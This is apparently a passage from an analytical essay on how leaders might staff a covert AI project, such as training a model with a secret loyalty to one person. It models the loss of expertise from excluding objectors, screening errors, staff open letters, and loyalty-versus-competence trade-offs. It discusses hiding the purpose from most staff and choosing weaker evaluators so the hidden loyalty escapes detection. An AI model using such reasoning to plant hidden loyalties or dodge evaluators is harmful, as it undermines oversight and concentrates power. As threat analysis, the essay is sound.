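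*M* can also grow. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly. A project lasting a year or two could therefore train some of its contributors, but it would probably have to recruit a core team that already had the skills. If it took 30 people from a pool of 150, a fifth of the field's leading researchers would disappear from their jobs. Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of the top researchers, and the absence of that many would be hard to miss.

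### How much skill a project would lose

Suppose that skill in the pool follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that skilled people are no more likely to object than anyone else. The leaders would take the best *N* of *M* people if no one objected, but only the best *N* of *a* × *M* once objectors are excluded.

We can measure the loss in standard deviations, a unit of spread. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The average skill of the top fraction *p* is

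φ(*z*) / *p*

standard deviations above the average of the whole pool. Here *z* is the cut-off that a fraction *p* of people exceed, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at that point.

For example, a team of 30 from a pool of 5,000 would ordinarily be the top 0.6 per cent, and its members would average 2.83 standard deviations above the pool's mean. If only 30 per cent of the pool were willing, the leaders would choose from 1,500 people. The team would then be the top 2 per cent of those, and its average would fall by 0.41 standard deviations to 2.42.

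| Talent pool | People needed | Loss if 10% are willing | Loss if 30% are willing | Loss if 50% are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1.75 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 30 | not possible | 0.85 | 0.43 |

(This is arithmetic and comes from no source. The shares are assumptions, and the losses are in standard deviations.)

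Large teams lose more expertise because their leaders have to recruit from much further down the ranking. If 30 per cent of a pool of 5,000 people are willing, the leaders can fill a team of 30 by about the 100th best person, who is still exceptional. To fill a team of 500, they have to go to about the 1,667th, a third of the way down. In a pool of 150, even a team of 30 takes them to about the 100th person and uses two-thirds of the willing candidates.

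So even a small team can lose expertise by excluding objectors if very few people can do the work. Shrinking the team also helps less than we might expect. If AI systems cut a team of 150 to 45, the loss of expertise with 30 per cent of people willing to take part would fall from 0.51 to 0.43.

Ability may not follow a bell curve. People at frontier companies have passed a difficult selection, so most of them might be fairly close in ability, with a few far ahead. In an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the loss with 30 per cent willing is about 1.2 standard deviations for a team of any size. Small teams would then have no advantage, and every figure in that column of the table would be too low.

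It is also unclear what a standard deviation of skill is worth, because nobody seems to have measured it for this group. If each one doubled a person's output, a loss of 0.41 would cost a typical team member about a quarter of their output and a loss of 0.85 would cost about 45 per cent. (The doubling is invented.)

### One company's staff as the pool

A group hiding inside a company can't easily recruit from its competitors. OpenAI's credits for GPT-5 list 483 names, by hand count. If the compartment draws its 60 technical staff from this pool and 30 per cent of the pool is willing to join, it loses about 0.71 standard deviations of expertise. That is more than a team of 150 would lose by recruiting from the worldwide pool of 5,000.

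But the share of employees willing to take part depends heavily on what is being kept secret. These companies routinely keep a new model's abilities from outsiders, and most employees presumably accept this. If 90 per cent were willing to work on such a project, the loss would be only about 0.05.

Far fewer people would knowingly help to give a model a secret loyalty to one person. However, only eight of the company compartment's technical staff would have to know about it. If 10 per cent of the 483 were willing, those eight would be about one standard deviation worse than the best eight. Averaged over all 60 technical staff, this is a loss of only 0.13. (This is arithmetic, and the shares are assumptions.)

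Worryingly, because most of its objectors can work on it without knowing, the more objectionable project loses less skill overall than a project that has 30 per cent willing but must tell everyone. The 0.13 is probably too low, since the eight would have to come from the company's post-training and evaluation staff, not from all 483 people. It also gives everyone's skill equal weight, although a mistake by one of these eight could reveal the project.

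### Telling who would object

The calculation so far assumes that leaders know who is willing. They could ask, but if 30 per cent are willing, they would have to ask about 100 people to find 30, and the other 70 would know the secret without any stake in keeping it. Leaders therefore have a strong reason to guess people's attitudes before telling them anything.

Suppose that their method of guessing accepts 80 per cent of willing people and 10 per cent of objectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 are willing, and 240 of these pass. Another 70 of the 700 objectors pass as well. So 70 of the 310 people admitted, or about 23 per cent, are objectors. A team of 30 would have about seven. In general, the share of objectors among those admitted is

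(1 − *a*) × *f* / (*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*),

where *s* is the share of willing people who pass and *f* is the share of objectors who pass.

| Share of the pool that is willing | Objectors in a team of 30 if 10% of them pass | Objectors in a team of 30 if 1% of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 3 |
| 30% | 7 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.04 |

(This is arithmetic and comes from no source. Both columns assume that 80 per cent of willing people pass.)

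A screening method that sounds accurate can thus fail badly when most people object, so the projects most at risk from objectors will also admit the most of them.

Schons and colleagues provide a rough comparison for the assumption that 10 per cent of objectors pass. Their best method of recognising machine-learning researchers from LinkedIn profiles found 79 per cent of them and wrongly accepted 7.4 per cent of everyone else. These error rates are close to the ones assumed here, but people advertise their skills on LinkedIn and have no similar reason to advertise what they would refuse to do. Colleagues who have worked together for years would know more about each other, while an outsider recruiting strangers might do considerably worse.

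If leaders were stricter and accepted only 40 per cent of willing people and 1 per cent of objectors, a team of 30 would have about two objectors instead of seven. But they would also turn away many capable people who would have joined. That would leave them 635 of the 5,000 people in the pool to choose from instead of 1,550, and raise the loss of skill from 0.40 to 0.75 standard deviations.

The effect of seven objectors depends on what they do. If each had a 20 per cent chance of reporting the project (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be 79 per cent. The 23 willing members would add very little to this at the leak rates used earlier. An objector might also resign without explanation or deliberately do the work badly.

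### What the staff letters show

There seems to be no published survey of whether AI researchers would join a secret project. The closest evidence is open letters, which show that employees can act together but not how many would refuse to join.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

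The letter signed by 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees does not show that as many would resist a covert project. They were supporting their chief executive, Sam Altman, the sort of person who might lead one. They also risked little, because Microsoft had promised them all jobs, according to the letter quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he was on the board that had removed Altman. Some people may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had, and members of a secret project would have no such list of signatures to see.

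If anything, the letter suggests that a popular leader could find plenty of willing people. It also suggests that a leader who lost the staff's support could lose the whole company in a weekend, which is a good reason to keep a covert project secret even internally.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, warns that automated research could make AI progress too fast to understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow that progress. The letter had 1,324 signatories at the start of August, according to Willison (2026). Sutskever, who now works at Safe Superintelligence, is among them.

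Dividing the 1,324 signatories by 5,000 gives 26 per cent, but this is an unreliable estimate of the share of objectors. Some signatories may not be technical staff, and the 5,000 is a rough figure from the previous year. More importantly, signing was not an act of defiance. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories.

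The signatories didn't all want the same thing either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. It also quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who didn't know what form the tools should take. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the wording for letting people sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet. That wording made the letter more popular but weaker evidence of what its signatories would refuse to do.

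In a third letter, in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. This letter is more relevant because the signers objected to particular purposes, as an objector to a covert project would. But they asked their employers to refuse, which is much easier than refusing an order themselves, and they were a small share of the two companies' staff.

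They also said they had written in public because they thought the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this strategy works only if "none of us know where the others stand". In a covert project, each member might privately object but believe that everyone else approved. All 30 people might then continue with work they might all have refused if they could have talked freely.

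### Why more people might agree

A project with a large enough budget could presumably persuade some people who would otherwise refuse to join. Companies already pay very high prices for experienced researchers, which Luan told Heath is rational because there are so few of them.

Governments have used pay in this way before. Scher and colleagues mention Project Overcast, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, and the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. But both groups badly needed jobs. A leading AI researcher today may already be rich and could find a new job within a week, so pay is likely to work better on junior staff.

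Leaders might also reveal the purpose gradually. Somebody who has worked on a model for a year before learning what it is for has colleagues they like, perhaps shares they would lose by leaving, and some responsibility for what has already happened. They may stay even if they would have refused at the start. Beri and Baker's finding that at most a third of whistleblowers had been complicit fits this idea, although there may have been fewer complicit people to begin with. Gradual disclosure is also risky, because an objector who learns the truth late knows far more than one who refused at the first meeting.

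Other people would join because they believed in the project. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. An employee who agreed could decide that the safest outcome was for their own company to get ahead quietly. Another employee, equally worried about this pressure, might report the covert project instead.

The law could increase or reduce the number of willing researchers. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, so a ban on dangerous AI research would deter many of them. A government running its own project could make the work legal and call it patriotic. The state project may therefore find willing staff more easily than the newcomer, even though it needs more of them.

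Companies can also change the mix of attitudes among their staff over time. In *Ten people on the inside*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagines an AI company in which only ten employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI. One reader suggested that such a company might decide such people always cause problems and stop hiring them. This could happen without anyone planning a covert project, but it would make one easier to staff later.

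Resignations have a similar effect. People in the same discussion disagreed about how many safety researchers had left AI companies in protest. One participant thought only one or two had, but another remembered about six who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A third, who had talked to many of those who had left, said most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Whatever the reasons for these departures, the people who remain are probably more willing on average to join a covert project. But the company has openly lost some expertise before any such project begins to choose its staff.

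### If the best people or one speciality object most

The figures above assume that skill and willingness are unrelated. If the best people object more often, the loss is greater. Suppose that only 15 per cent of the top 100 people in the pool of 5,000 are willing, while 30 per cent of everyone else is. A team of 30 now loses 0.64 standard deviations instead of 0.41. If 60 per cent of the top 100 are willing, it loses only 0.17. (This is arithmetic, and the shares are assumptions.)

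Objectors may be more common at the top, since a famous researcher can refuse and easily find another job. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) uses a similar idea in a model of dictatorship, where subordinates choose how loyal to be and able ones have less to lose if the dictator falls. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as several of Anthropic's co-founders.

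But senior people also have the most to gain if a project succeeds. They are more likely to own a large part of the company, to know its leaders personally and to have chosen its goals. The chief scientists' signatures are poor evidence of what they would do if their own company had a secret lead. Senior people could easily be less likely to object than junior staff, in which case a covert project would lose very little expertise by excluding objectors.

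Objectors may also be concentrated in one speciality. This matters because a spare data engineer can't replace a missing evaluator, so the condition *a* × *M* ≥ *N* has to hold separately for each kind of work. Suppose that a company has 20 suitable evaluators and the project needs three who will keep its purpose secret. If each of the 20 has a 30 per cent chance of being willing, the chance of finding fewer than three is about 4 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent each, the project will probably fail to find three (68 per cent). (This is arithmetic, and the numbers of evaluators and the shares are invented.)

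Safety evaluation is the speciality most likely to be short of willing people, because many choose the work out of worry about what AI could do. The Decoder notes that safety researchers are well represented among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, including Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

A project that excludes objectors might not notice the lost expertise at first, because the training run would go normally and fewer people would report problems. Kokotajlo fears that a small secret group would wrongly believe its system was safe, which becomes more plausible if the group has turned away the people best at finding faults. The project could become much more dangerous even if the average skill of its staff barely fell.

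The leaders could ask less worried people to do the evaluations, or rely more on AI agents. A competent engineer can run a test somebody else has designed, but deciding what to test and recognising when a good score is misleading take more experience. If the tests would reveal the hidden purpose, the leaders may also prefer a less thorough evaluator.

### Rulers who choose loyalty over ability

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) examines a similar problem in politics, where a ruler must choose a close adviser, or vizier, who might betray him to an enemy. A capable vizier is more useful because he can tell which enemies are dangerous. But he can also tell when an enemy is likely to win, and so when he would gain from betraying the ruler. Weak rulers in particular may therefore prefer a mediocre vizier.

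A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that a plot against the ruler has an even chance of succeeding. A vizier who joins it gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, while one who stays loyal gets 0. A vizier who can't judge the plot's chances would lose 0.5 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. Now suppose that his judgement of whether a plot will succeed is right with probability *c*. If he thinks this one will succeed, he can expect

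*c* − 2 × (1 − *c*)

from joining, which is positive when *c* is above two-thirds. The ruler is safe only with a vizier who is wrong at least a third of the time. (The payoffs are invented, and the original model is more detailed.)

In the tables above, the leaders want the most skilled people but lose some of them because they object. In the vizier model, the ruler would turn down the best candidate even if nobody had moral objections, because skill itself makes a person dangerous.

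The vizier model fits most jobs in a covert AI project badly. An engineer who writes excellent code for the chips is no better than a poor one at judging when to betray the leaders. Whistleblowers also usually have moral motives, so they may come forward even when it is plainly against their interests, which the vizier in the example would never do. A ruler needs only one vizier, but the company compartment needs dozens of people, and a leader who deliberately filled the whole team with mediocre researchers would probably not get a frontier model.

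It applies better to evaluators and to whoever reviews the agents' records. More capable people in these roles are more likely to discover a hidden purpose and could take more convincing evidence to a journalist or regulator. A leader could reasonably want an excellent training team and a second-rate evaluation team. In the example, a milder punishment also makes betrayal more attractive. If the vizier lost only 1 when a plot failed, any judgement better than a coin toss would make him dangerous. Companies can dismiss or sue people but can't imprison them, so fear alone would give their leaders little protection from capable staff.

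Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the adviser may try to take the ruler's place. This model may fit the project's deputy leader better. Rulers in it generally choose moderately competent deputies, though a highly competent ruler can risk appointing a highly competent one. Some rulers have no deputy, especially if they are incompetent themselves or power is very valuable.

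A deputy assigned to train a secret loyalty into a model could make it loyal to themselves instead of the leader. A leader with enough technical knowledge to check the work could risk appointing a brilliant deputy, but one who couldn't check it would be safer with someone less able, who would also be more likely to get the training wrong.

In a later working paper, Egorov and Sonin find that a ruler with more to lose puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. They use this to explain how regimes make disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop. A leader who expected enormous power from a model, or prison if the plan were exposed, would be under similar pressure to choose trusted friends over better researchers.

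We can't use any of these models to estimate how many standard deviations a real leader would give up. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the 2011 paper's two researchers calls its model a "toy model" and says such models are often impractical for precise estimates. The models were also built for governments, where an incompetent minister can stay in office for years. Incompetence shows up sooner in AI training, at least during pretraining, because the AI's errors stop falling. A leader who favoured loyalty there would soon have to choose between bringing in better people and accepting a weaker AI.
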